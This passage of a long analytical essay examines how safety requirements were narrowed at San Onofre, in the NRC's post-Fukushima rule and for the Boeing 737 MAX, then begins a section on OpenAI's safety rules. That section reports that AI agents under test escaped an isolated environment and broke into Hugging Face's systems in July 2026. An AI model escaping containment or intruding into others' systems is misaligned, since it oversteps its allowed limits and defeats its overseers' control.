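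The plan also left the licensed maximum at 100 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked what would legally stop Edison from exceeding a limit it had set for itself. Hall's last question in December 2012 addressed the same gap by requiring Edison either to explain how its submission demonstrated integrity up to 100 percent or to supply an assessment of tube-to-tube wear that covered full power. The activist Ace Hoffman (2013) reproduced the question's wording in *The NRC AIT Team's Review Of The SONGS Original Steam Generators (OSGs)*.

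Edison chose to supply the assessment and delivered it on 14 March 2013. By then Unit 2's tubes had operated for 20.6 months, and Edison could vouch for only eleven more months at full power. In a statement published by Edison, Dietrich said the company had "no intent to restart Unit 2 at full power" and presented the result as proof of its safety margin.

Three weeks later, Edison asked to change the text as well. *Amendment Application Number 263* (Dietrich, 2013) proposed two footnotes that would apply for one fuel cycle.

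| Term in the Unit 2 licence | Existing upper limit | Upper limit with the footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Full range of normal operating conditions" | 3,438 megawatts | 2,406.6 megawatts |
| "Normal steady state full power operation" | 3,438 megawatts | 2,406.6 megawatts |
| Maximum authorised power | 3,438 megawatts | 2,406.6 megawatts |

If the March assessment was correct, the tubes would have met the old wording for more than twice the 150 days before the first inspection. Edison sought the amendment anyway because the NRC might not finish reviewing the assessment by 24 May, when Edison wanted its answer. The company cited customers' demand for electricity that summer. The fuel cycle would have lasted much longer than the first run, roughly 18 to 24 months of operation according to the NRC's *License Amendment Request*.

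Edison argued that the footnotes did not relieve it of any requirement, because it would still have to demonstrate tube integrity at every power level it was allowed to use. NRC staff provisionally agreed that the change involved "no significant hazards consideration". If that finding had become final, the agency could have issued the amendment before any hearing, under the procedure in its *Application and Amendment to Facility Operating License* (2013).

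Opponents replied that the licence set its safety margins for a plant that could run at full power. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that Edison could not avoid the integrity requirement by running the reactor at lower power, and that allowing this without a licence amendment would set a precedent. Edison then applied for an amendment. In comments filed by Friends of the Earth and NRDC, the engineer John Large objected that the amendment involved no physical change beyond the lower power and the inspection date.

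The footnotes would have narrowed the requirement, because the tubes would no longer have had to withstand full power. But Edison would also have lost the right to run at full power. If the plant with the slow pressure sensor limits its rule to full power, it can still start up, but no rule protects it while it does. At San Onofre, the requirement would still have covered every power level at which the reactor could legally operate. In that respect the amendment improved on the October plan, which relied on a voluntary limit. The generators would still have been defective, however, and whether the power limit counted as a repair depended on a prediction that nobody had tested in them.

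### The licensing board's decision

The environmental group Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC in June 2012, arguing that the agency's review of the restart was in effect a licence amendment, which would entitle the public to ask for a hearing. The commissioners referred this question to a licensing board of three administrative judges. Edison and the NRC staff wanted the board to consider only the four-page letter of March 2012. The board considered the whole process the letter had started, including the restart plan, and on 13 May 2013 it ruled for Friends of the Earth on three independent grounds.

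The first was the wording of the technical specification. A reactor that could run only up to 70 percent power could not satisfy a requirement that extended to 100 percent. This follows if the tubes were unfit for full power, but Edison's March assessment claimed that they were fit for another eleven months at full power. The board cited the eleven months to show how far the generators fell short of the originals, which had lasted about 28 years, but it did not discuss whether the assessment satisfied the requirement.

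Its second ground was independent of that dispute. The safety analysis report assumed that the design had ruled out dangerous vibration, and experience at Unit 3 had shown this to be false for generators of the same design. Running Unit 2 would be outside the scope of its licence until the NRC had rigorously reviewed a new analysis. The proposed footnotes did not address this problem.

The third ground was that the restart would be an experiment. Edison would run the reactor, stop it and inspect every tube to find out whether its theory was right. The theory had a poor record of predicting in-plane vibration. AREVA acknowledged in its assessment that tubes elsewhere had stayed stable despite calculations that predicted instability. In earlier tests, engineers had failed to cause in-plane vibration even with flows up to three times the threshold for out-of-plane vibration. Those errors were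 on the cautious side, but they meant there was little data on when the instability begins.

The board held that this experiment met the eighth criterion of 10 CFR 50.59. Edison objected that the criterion covers changes to the method of evaluation, not to its inputs. The board replied that the existing analysis had failed and had to change radically. That is true but does not quite answer the objection, and this was probably the weakest of the three grounds.

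The judges left the NRC staff to decide whether 70 percent power was safe. On 7 June 2013, the last day for appeals against the ruling and before the staff had given an answer, Edison announced that it would retire both reactors. It withdrew the amendment request and gave no reason for the closure in its formal letter to the NRC. In December, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), the commissioners vacated the board's decision because the dispute was moot, and took no position on its merits. The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, agreed that precedent required vacating the decision but worried that doing so would look like a rejection of the board's reasoning.

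### The inspector general's findings

In October 2014, the NRC's inspector general reported on whether Edison should have sought approval for the generators. NRC inspectors had examined Edison's paperwork for the Unit 2 replacement in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine sample, and had accepted its conclusion that no amendment was necessary. Specialists who reread the file after the shutdown found insufficiently supported conclusions and changes of method that Edison had not listed for screening. The inspector general found "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had reached the right answer.

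The special inspection after the leak identified two changes in Edison's methods of analysis that might have required approval under the eighth criterion. The rule allows an operator to switch to another method if the NRC has approved that method for the "intended" application. The NRC closed the issue because it had approved the methods for "similar" applications at other plants. The inspector general objected that such approvals did not satisfy the rule. In effect, the NRC had loosened its own requirement by interpretation, while the text stayed the same.

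Senior officials still disagreed. The leader of the special inspection thought no amendment had been necessary, though inspecting a sample could have missed something. The acting head of the reactor office said gaps in the records made it impossible to tell. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that Edison should have applied for one, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. That last judgement was made in hindsight, and a reviewer who relied on Mitsubishi's model might also have missed the vibration.

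The inspector general also found problems with safety analysis reports, the baseline for all such comparisons. Operators must update these reports every two years, and NRC project managers are supposed to review each update within 90 days. In the two branches that the inspector general checked, they had met that deadline for 5 of the 21 latest updates and had taken more than a year to review 9. San Onofre had submitted six updates in ten years, and the NRC had documented reviews of two. According to the former deputy head, regional staff discovered after the leak that the plant's report did not reflect many changes Edison had made to its steam generators over 25 years. The NRC (2015) later announced 17 actions to improve its oversight, some meant to give it better assurance that plants comply with 10 CFR 50.59.

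## The US nuclear rule after Fukushima: a requirement removed before adoption

In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners removed a requirement from a rule their staff had drafted after the Fukushima accident. It would have made plant owners protect their emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as up-to-date estimates indicated, which could be worse than the designers had assumed. The requirement had never been in force, so whether removing it counts as a narrowing depends on what the final rule is compared with.

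### Old flood estimates and new equipment

A nuclear plant's design basis includes the worst flood and earthquake it must withstand. Engineers estimate both before construction from the site's historical records, with a margin for gaps in those records. The plant may then run for decades while scientists learn more about these hazards.

Fukushima Daiichi was originally designed for a tsunami of about 3 metres. Its owner, TEPCO, later raised the estimate to about 6 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but by 2011 the company had built no defence against one. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami of more than 14 metres then disabled most of its backup supplies. The main and backup systems were exposed to the same wave because the plant relied on a single outdated estimate.

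On 12 July 2011, an NRC task force reported on the lessons of Fukushima for US plants. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the task force found no imminent risk but made 12 recommendations. It also concluded that the NRC could strengthen its rules by adding explicit requirements for "beyond-design-basis" events, which are more severe than those a plant was designed to withstand.

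On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for an indefinite loss of its installed alternating-current power. Owners had to be able to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel cool and protect the containment. They bought portable generators, pumps and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment. A second order required reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold spent fuel. The same day, the NRC sent letters telling owners to re-estimate their flood and earthquake hazards with current information. For floods, they had to use the NRC's methods for new reactors.

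This left open which flood the new pumps and generators had to survive. In November 2014 the staff asked the commissioners to affirm that the planned rule had to cover the re-evaluated floods to ensure "adequate protection", the basic level of safety that the NRC must guarantee. The commissioners answered in a March 2015 memorandum but later disagreed about what they had decided.

### The draft and the adopted text

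The NRC published a proposed rule in November 2015 and received 20 public submissions. On 15 December 2016 its executive director, Victor McCree, sent the commissioners the staff's final draft (McCree 2016, *Draft Final Rule*). They voted 25 months later, on 24 January 2019, and approved a shorter version by three votes to two, along party lines. The rule took effect on 9 September 2019 as 10 CFR 50.155.

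The table compares the staff's draft, the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, with the adopted text in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (2026).

| Subject | Staff draft, December 2016 | Adopted rule, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluated floods and earthquakes | Owners must address the effects if the new estimate exceeds the design basis | No mention |
| Protection of emergency equipment | Against design-basis hazards and, for equipment used to address the new estimates, against those too | Against design-basis hazards only |
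| Plans for losing all alternating-current power | Required | Required |
| Plans for explosions and large fires | Required | Required |
| Water-level monitoring in fuel pools | Required | Required |
| Staffing and communications | Required | Left to guidance |
| Drills | First within four years, then at least every eight | Left to guidance |
| Training | Required, by a specified method | Required, with no specified method |
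| Estimated one-time cost to the industry | $128 million | $7.2 million |

The cost figures exclude what owners had already spent to comply with the 2012 orders. The staff attributed most of the $128 million to the re-evaluated hazards.

The adopted rule requires owners to protect equipment only against natural events "equivalent in magnitude to the phenomena assumed for developing the design basis". Suppose a plant's design basis includes a flood of 5 metres and the new estimate is 7 metres. The draft would have required the owner to have a way of coping with the 7-metre flood and to protect the equipment used to do so. The adopted rule allows the owner to store its pumps at 6 metres, which is above the design-basis flood but below the new estimate.

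The draft let an owner either adapt its general plan for a loss of power or write a separate plan for the particular flood. A separate plan could use any equipment that the flood would not disable, including the plant's normal power supply.

Compared with the draft, the final rule relocated staffing, communications and drills to guidance. These subjects had also been in guidance under the 2012 orders, so the commissioners declined to make them binding but did not demote them. They had made a similar choice in 2015, when the staff wanted to require severe accident guidelines. The NRC had relied on these voluntary documents when it stopped requiring hydrogen recombiners in 2003. Stephen Burns, then the chairman, voted to remove the requirement for the guidelines from the proposal before the NRC published it (Burns, *Chairman Burns Comments on SECY-15-0065*), and the guidelines stayed voluntary.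 He was one of the two dissenters in 2019.

### The majority's case

The majority consisted of the chairman, Kristine Svinicki, and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright. Their legal argument relied on the Backfit Rule, 10 CFR 50.109, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on plants it has already licensed. The NRC can impose whatever is necessary for adequate protection. For anything more, it must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. A similar rule protects holders of newer types of licence.

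The staff believed that the hazard requirement did not have to pass this cost test because it was already part of the 2012 order on emergency equipment, which the NRC had justified as necessary for adequate protection. The staff added in their draft that the requirement would be necessary for adequate protection even if it were new.

In its edits to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016), the majority argued that the commissioners had never given the affirmation the staff requested in 2014. If they had, they would have been obliged to consider whether the public faced an imminent threat, and nobody had produced an analysis of that question. The majority concluded that the 2012 orders were sufficient for adequate protection and that anything further had to pass the cost test.

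A new estimate above the design basis also does not prove that an old plant is unsafe. The modern methods are meant to set the level of protection for a new licence, and their safety margin comes from cautious assumptions at each step of the calculation. In 2015 the commissioners had told the staff to make the assessments more realistic by removing excess caution and looking for places with too little. The majority concluded that applying the results to every plant would not substantially increase safety.

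Plants would still face individual reviews under the 2012 letters. In the decision recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the commissioners told NRC staff to keep using that process to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. A review could require more than the draft rule, such as a permanent flood wall instead of a better place to store pumps. It could also spare an owner from spending money on protection against a flood that would add almost nothing to the plant's risk.

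The case for individual reviews is reasonable, but other parts of the argument are weaker. The NRC based its 2012 order on adequate protection and issued it eight months after the task force had found no imminent risk. The commissioners could therefore have made the same adequate-protection finding about the new hazards without declaring an emergency. In discussing the hazard requirement, the majority also did not estimate how much risk it would have removed.

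The majority also argued that the requirement could limit owners' flexibility. Public commenters had asked for more flexibility, but they wanted the requirement moved to another paragraph and broadened to allow alternative approaches. The staff had already made both changes in the 2016 draft.

### The dissenters' case

Burns and Jeff Baran voted against the final rule. Baran explained why in a letter to two senators on 2 May 2019, published by the NRC (2019). He called the decision a "complete U-turn" because, by his account, the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found that adequate protection required standards based on the new hazards. No public comment had questioned the need for the requirement, and nobody, including the industry's trade association, had told him they wanted it removed.

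Both dissenters objected that plant owners would not have to use newer flood and earthquake data in their plans, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Burns had kept that requirement when he edited the NRC staff's draft, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*. The majority replied that in March 2015 the commissioners did not give the affirmation the staff had requested. This is a fair point about legal form, but it does not explain why the commission had let its staff develop and publish a rule containing the requirement.

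Baran's main technical objection was that emergency equipment is useful only if it survives the event that makes it necessary. Owners hold FLEX equipment for disasters worse than the design basis, but the adopted rule requires them to protect it only against events up to the design basis. A flood larger than that could disable a plant's normal power and its portable generators together, much as the tsunami disabled several layers of supply at Fukushima. The rule still requires plans for help from off site, which a local flood might not affect, though that help would take time to arrive.

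He also rejected the argument that individual reviews could replace the rule. He wrote that the NRC had always intended to have both, because a possible change to one plant's licence does not justify leaving equipment exposed across the country. Individual reviews also shift the burden of proof to the NRC. The draft would have required every owner whose new estimate exceeded the design basis to act. Without that requirement, the NRC has to justify each new demand at each plant under the Backfit Rule.

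Baran added that many of the old flood estimates were decades old and that climate change would alter the frequency and intensity of floods and hurricanes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) similarly criticized obsolete methods. The majority's point about cautious assumptions is only a partial answer, because it explains why a new estimate might be too high but doesn't show that the old one is high enough.

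### What the plants had already done

By the end of 2016, most of the safety improvements that followed Fukushima were in place at US plants. All operating plants complied with the order on emergency equipment, so their having pumps and generators was not in dispute. Owners had also installed software for estimating radiation doses from several damaged reactors at once, and had committed to maintaining it. The staff had dropped a proposed requirement for that software from its draft because the requirement could not meet the cost test.

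Most of the industry had also dealt with the new flood and earthquake estimates voluntarily, as even some critics of the decision accepted. But the rule lets an owner change its arrangements without the NRC's approval if the new arrangements still satisfy the rule and the owner keeps a record. This test is simpler than the eight questions in 10 CFR 50.59, although other change controls may apply. An owner that moved its pumps above the re-evaluated flood level could later move them back down to the design-basis level, unless some other commitment prevents it.

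In the draft that Burns edited, the NRC staff wrote that for many owners, dealing with the new estimates was the main factor in how soon they could comply with the rule. The draft required action only where a new estimate exceeded the design basis, so that statement suggests that this was the case at many plants, but it does not give a number.

### How far this was a narrowing

The adopted rule is stronger than the regulations before Fukushima. It made the 2012 orders permanent and extended them to future plants, so an auditor who compared only the regulations in force before and after 2019 would find no loss.

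The adopted rule is clearly narrower than the staff's draft, since it allows an owner to leave equipment exposed to a flood that the draft would have covered. This does less harm than repealing a working rule would have, because no owner was relieved of a duty that everyone agreed it had. But inspectors can't cite an owner under this rule for ignoring the new hazard, just as they couldn't if the NRC had adopted the requirement and then repealed it.

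It is harder to judge whether the final rule requires less than the 2012 order did. If the staff were right that the order already covered the re-evaluated hazards, owners lost an existing duty when the NRC withdrew the order on 9 September 2022 and left the new rule in its place, but if the majority was right, that duty had never existed. The dissenters supported the staff's reading, as does the 2015 proposal, which the commissioners had allowed the staff to publish. In the majority's favor, the commissioners never explicitly made the finding that the staff requested. On balance, the decision narrowed what the NRC had told the public it intended to require, and it may also have narrowed what the NRC already required.

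The re-evaluations corrected the outdated knowledge, but a better estimate does not protect a generator from flooding. Determining whether anyone repaired the underlying fault requires checking each plant's review results and the changes its owner made.

The NRC disclosed the removal in the notice that accompanied the final rule, under the heading "Removal of Requirements To Address Seismic and Flooding Reevaluated Hazards", and published the majority's edits. But its announcement, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons*, described the staff as responding to public comments by "removing, reorganising, clarifying and enhancing" parts of the draft. A reader could easily conclude that the public had asked for the hazard requirement to be removed and that the staff had agreed, when the staff had recommended keeping it.

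### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 rule had not changed by 10 July 2026, but the NRC was reviewing the regulations around it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and it lists the resulting projects in *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. None is specifically about the 2019 rule. The most relevant is a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, proposed on 16 July 2026. Public comments closed on 31 August, and the final version was due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

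The proposal would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", as the law firm Balch & Bingham explains in *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026). The NRC's staff would also have to publish guidance on how to sort events into the two groups. Because the 2019 rule depends on the boundary between them, a new definition could change what the rule covers without any edit to its text.

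## The Boeing 737 MAX: a pilot procedure in place of a design change

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots which emergency procedure to use if the aircraft's tail started forcing the nose down. The software that had forced the Lion Air plane's nose down stayed in service while Boeing worked on a replacement. On 10 March 2019, it contributed to the crash of a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines. The two crashes killed 346 people.

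### What MCAS did

The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high and the wings were close to stalling, or losing lift. FAA rules require smooth handling near a stall. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail.

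MCAS activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this with their trim switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

Such sensors were known to be fragile. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft. The report is the fullest public investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is harsh, but it quotes Boeing's internal records at length.

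Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

### More authority, old paperwork

In Boeing's original design for the MAX, MCAS acted only at high speed, when both the G-force and the angle of attack were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near stalls at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software safety engineer Dewi Daniels (2020) points out that Boeing also dropped the G-force condition, so a single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS.

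The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's low-speed role. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had run several tests before the redesign and had not repeated them afterward.

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

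Boeing denies hiding anything. It says it told regulators about the wider operating range on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff saw the new version operate during test flights. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review offers a plausible way to reconcile the accounts. It describes information about MCAS reaching the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, so that few people could see what the information meant as a whole.

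Boeing also had a motive for not drawing attention to MCAS. One of its main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees noted their concern that if they presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

As with the steam generators at San Onofre, the company making the change was largely judging it. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS at first, but delegated their approval to Boeing's own authorised staff in the last months before certification.

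None of this loosened the top-level requirements. Boeing's design documents stated that MCAS "shall not interfere with dive recovery" and must not interact objectionably with the pilot's flying. Those requirements remained in place after the redesign, and the aircraft violated them in both crashes. Daniels argues that the software did what its detailed requirements specified, and that those requirements described unsafe behaviour. The software could meet its detailed requirements while the aircraft violated the top-level ones because Boeing had not made the two sets consistent.

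### The four-second assumption

In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to stop an unwanted activation. It assumed they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a familiar emergency in which the motor keeps driving the tail surface, and respond within about four seconds. The standard response ends with pilots using two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond in time. In 2012 simulator sessions, one of its test pilots dealt with the problem in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a word the FAA uses for failures expected to kill several people. An engineer then asked whether to rate the failure as hazardous, assuming pilots would know about the system, or to "step up to catastrophic".

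Boeing chose the lower rating. According to its internal record, that rating depended on "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". Under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should never be catastrophic, so Boeing would have struggled to justify relying on a single sensor with the higher rating. Boeing then removed MCAS from the manual. Pilots still trained for a runaway stabiliser, but most had never heard of MCAS, the system most likely to cause a similar problem.

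A false sensor reading also looked different from the emergency pilots had practised. It set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with warnings about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all these warnings at once. The FAA had accepted the four-second figure because it matched the agency's own guidance, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting that guidance.

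In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly counteracted a test pilot's corrections, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. A meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the House committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react.

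### What pilots were told after the Lion Air crash

The fault had already appeared on the same aircraft the night before the crash. A mechanic had just installed a miscalibrated replacement sensor, and MCAS forced the nose down on the next flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next crew fought more than 20 activations before they lost control. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT), MCAS took its data only from the faulty sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots about the system.

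On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down repeatedly, for up to ten seconds at a time, until the pilots used the cut-out switches. The bulletin listed the alerts pilots might see and referred them to the existing procedure. It did not name MCAS or mention that many of the alerts could occur together.

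The FAA followed on 7 November with an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines. The agency acknowledged that the condition could lead to "possible impact with terrain" and required crews to follow the same procedure. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the name. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the system's role in the crash had still been unclear and that an unfamiliar name might have distracted pilots in an emergency.

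That concern is reasonable for a checklist, but it doesn't justify leaving MCAS out of the accompanying explanation. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS and required no training. She added that pilots would take longer to diagnose the problem because its symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

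Both documents also hid a second fault. The approved design required every MAX to have an alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than 20 percent of them had. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and had postponed the repair until 2020 without telling the FAA or its customers. The bulletin listed the alert with the qualification "if the AOA indicator option is installed", AOA being the angle of attack. A pilot reading this would think the alert was optional, when it was a required feature that did not work on most of the fleet.

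On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS. The omission of the name therefore lasted only a few days and cannot by itself explain the crash four months later. Boeing continued to resist more demanding training, and in January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it.

### Why the MAX kept flying

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The estimate covered decades of flying by thousands of aircraft, so it implied a much smaller risk for the few hundred in service that winter. The FAA let flights continue because it judged that the directive would keep the risk acceptable until Boeing delivered new software. Airlines could adopt the directive's procedure within days, and this speed helps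 explain why incident reviews choose procedures so often.

But the estimate itself assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee. Of the two crews that had faced the fault by then, one had crashed and the other had recovered with the help of a third pilot. Their experience gave little support to a figure of 99 percent, though it did not prove that the directive would fail, because neither crew had seen the new instructions.

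The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019. A draft dated 8 February found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of FAA regulations. The FAA was still reviewing the draft when the second MAX crashed, and never finished it.

On the Ethiopian flight, a sensor failed soon after take-off and MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the crew used the cut-out switches. They then could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel, probably because of the load on the tail at high speed, so they restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. The criticism is fair, since the speed made their task harder. It also shows how much the procedure demanded of pilots. The switches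 were of limited use unless pilots used them early and controlled the aircraft's speed amid false warnings.

Other countries grounded the MAX first. The FAA did so on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash.

### The redesign

The MAX remained grounded in the United States until 18 November 2020. *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands first among its safety issues. In 2019, Boeing had announced changes to address both, but the FAA required more than those changes before the MAX could return to service.

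| Fault | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS trusted one sensor | It compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree |
| It could activate again and again on a false reading | It activates only once |
| Its commands could overpower the pilots | A limit ensures that they can always override it with the control column |
| An error in one flight computer could move the stabiliser | The two flight computers check each other |
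| The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | New display software makes it work on all of them |
| Manuals omitted MCAS, and pilots had not practised for its failure | Manuals describe it, and pilots train in a simulator |
| Some stabiliser wiring was too close together | Airlines separate the wires |
| A miscalibrated sensor could go unnoticed | Airlines test the sensors before the aircraft returns to service |

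The first three changes repaired the underlying fault in MCAS, because they work even if the pilots do nothing. They also brought the MAX close to the tanker's design, which suggests that Boeing could have made the repair from the start. The simulator training, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid, became an additional safeguard.

The redesign left one weakness, because a computer comparing two sensors can detect a disagreement but cannot always tell which reading is wrong. When the sensors disagree, MCAS stays off, but the faulty sensor can still make the control column shake and trigger other false warnings. Two later disputes were about how much the rules should let Boeing rely on pilots to handle problems like this.

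### The crew-alerting deadline

Unlike most modern airliners, the 737 lacks a central system that ranks alerts by urgency and helps the crew find the right checklist. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without modern crew alerting after 27 December 2022. Boeing still had two versions of the MAX to certify, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. Both had seemed on track for the end of 2022, according to The Points Guy's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 after years of delays*, but they missed the deadline.

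Boeing asked for relief from the rule, arguing that two different alerting systems could confuse pilots who move between versions of the MAX. Its chief executive, David Calhoun, said in 2022 that the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the crash victims and the union of American Airlines' pilots opposed the change. They pointed out that confusing alerts had played a part in both crashes, which was why Congress had written the rule.

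The argument about consistency has some merit, but it could justify keeping an old cockpit forever, since any improvement makes a new version different from earlier ones. Congress lifted the deadline in December 2022 for aircraft whose applications were already pending. In return, it required Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Every MAX must have both within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

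The change narrowed the general requirement but added a partial repair. The original deadline would not have improved aircraft already in service, whereas the new condition covers the whole fleet, which was more than 2,300 aircraft at the end of June 2026, according to Boeing (2026). But the two improvements address known faults, and they do not replace a system that would help pilots deal with an unforeseen one.

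The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, which triggered the new requirements across the fleet (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Older aircraft therefore have until October 2029 to comply. The MAX 10 has the enhanced angle-of-attack system, and Boeing plans to extend it to the other versions (Military Aerospace, *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*, 2026). *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (Centre for Aviation, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the "full extent" of the 2020 Act. That is true of the Act as amended, but under the original deadline the FAA could not have certified the aircraft with the 737's traditional alerting system.

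### The anti-ice exemption

The second dispute concerned the system that heats the engine inlets to keep ice off them. Boeing discovered that if pilots left it on for more than about five minutes in dry air, the inlet could overheat and break up, and debris could strike the fuselage. In August 2023 the FAA again relied on a procedure. It ordered pilots of the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already in service, to use the system for no more than five minutes in dry air until Boeing could change the design.

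Boeing then asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 with the same defect, under an exemption that would last until the end of May 2026. It argued that no inlet had failed this way in service, that pilots of the other versions were already following the limit, and that a permanent repair was coming. Critics, including Senator Tammy Duckworth and the American Airlines pilots' union, replied that no alert would remind a busy crew to turn the system off, and that there was no reason to certify a new model with a known hazard. The critics had the stronger case, because the MAX 7 was not yet carrying passengers and the FAA could wait for the repair without grounding any airline's fleet.

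On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident brought new scrutiny of Boeing's safety practices, although the panel was unrelated to the anti-ice system. Boeing withdrew its request on 29 January and agreed to fix the design before certification.

The redesign took until 3 August 2026, when the FAA certified the MAX 7 with a system that prevents the inlet from overheating (FAA, 2026). The agency's statement did not mention a retrofit for the MAX 8 and MAX 9. Centre for Aviation's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) reports that Boeing was still working on approval of its anti-ice certification plan in November 2025. The exemption would have expired two months before the MAX 7 was certified, so if the redesign had taken as long with the exemption in place, Boeing would have had to ask for an extension or stop flying the aircraft.

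## OpenAI: safety rules before and after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can change its safety rules without a regulator's consent, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's consent to certify an aircraft with a known defect. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since changed much of how it trains and tests models. It has also said it is rewriting its frontier safety framework, but the latest public version dates from April 2025.

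### The April 2025 framework

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below.

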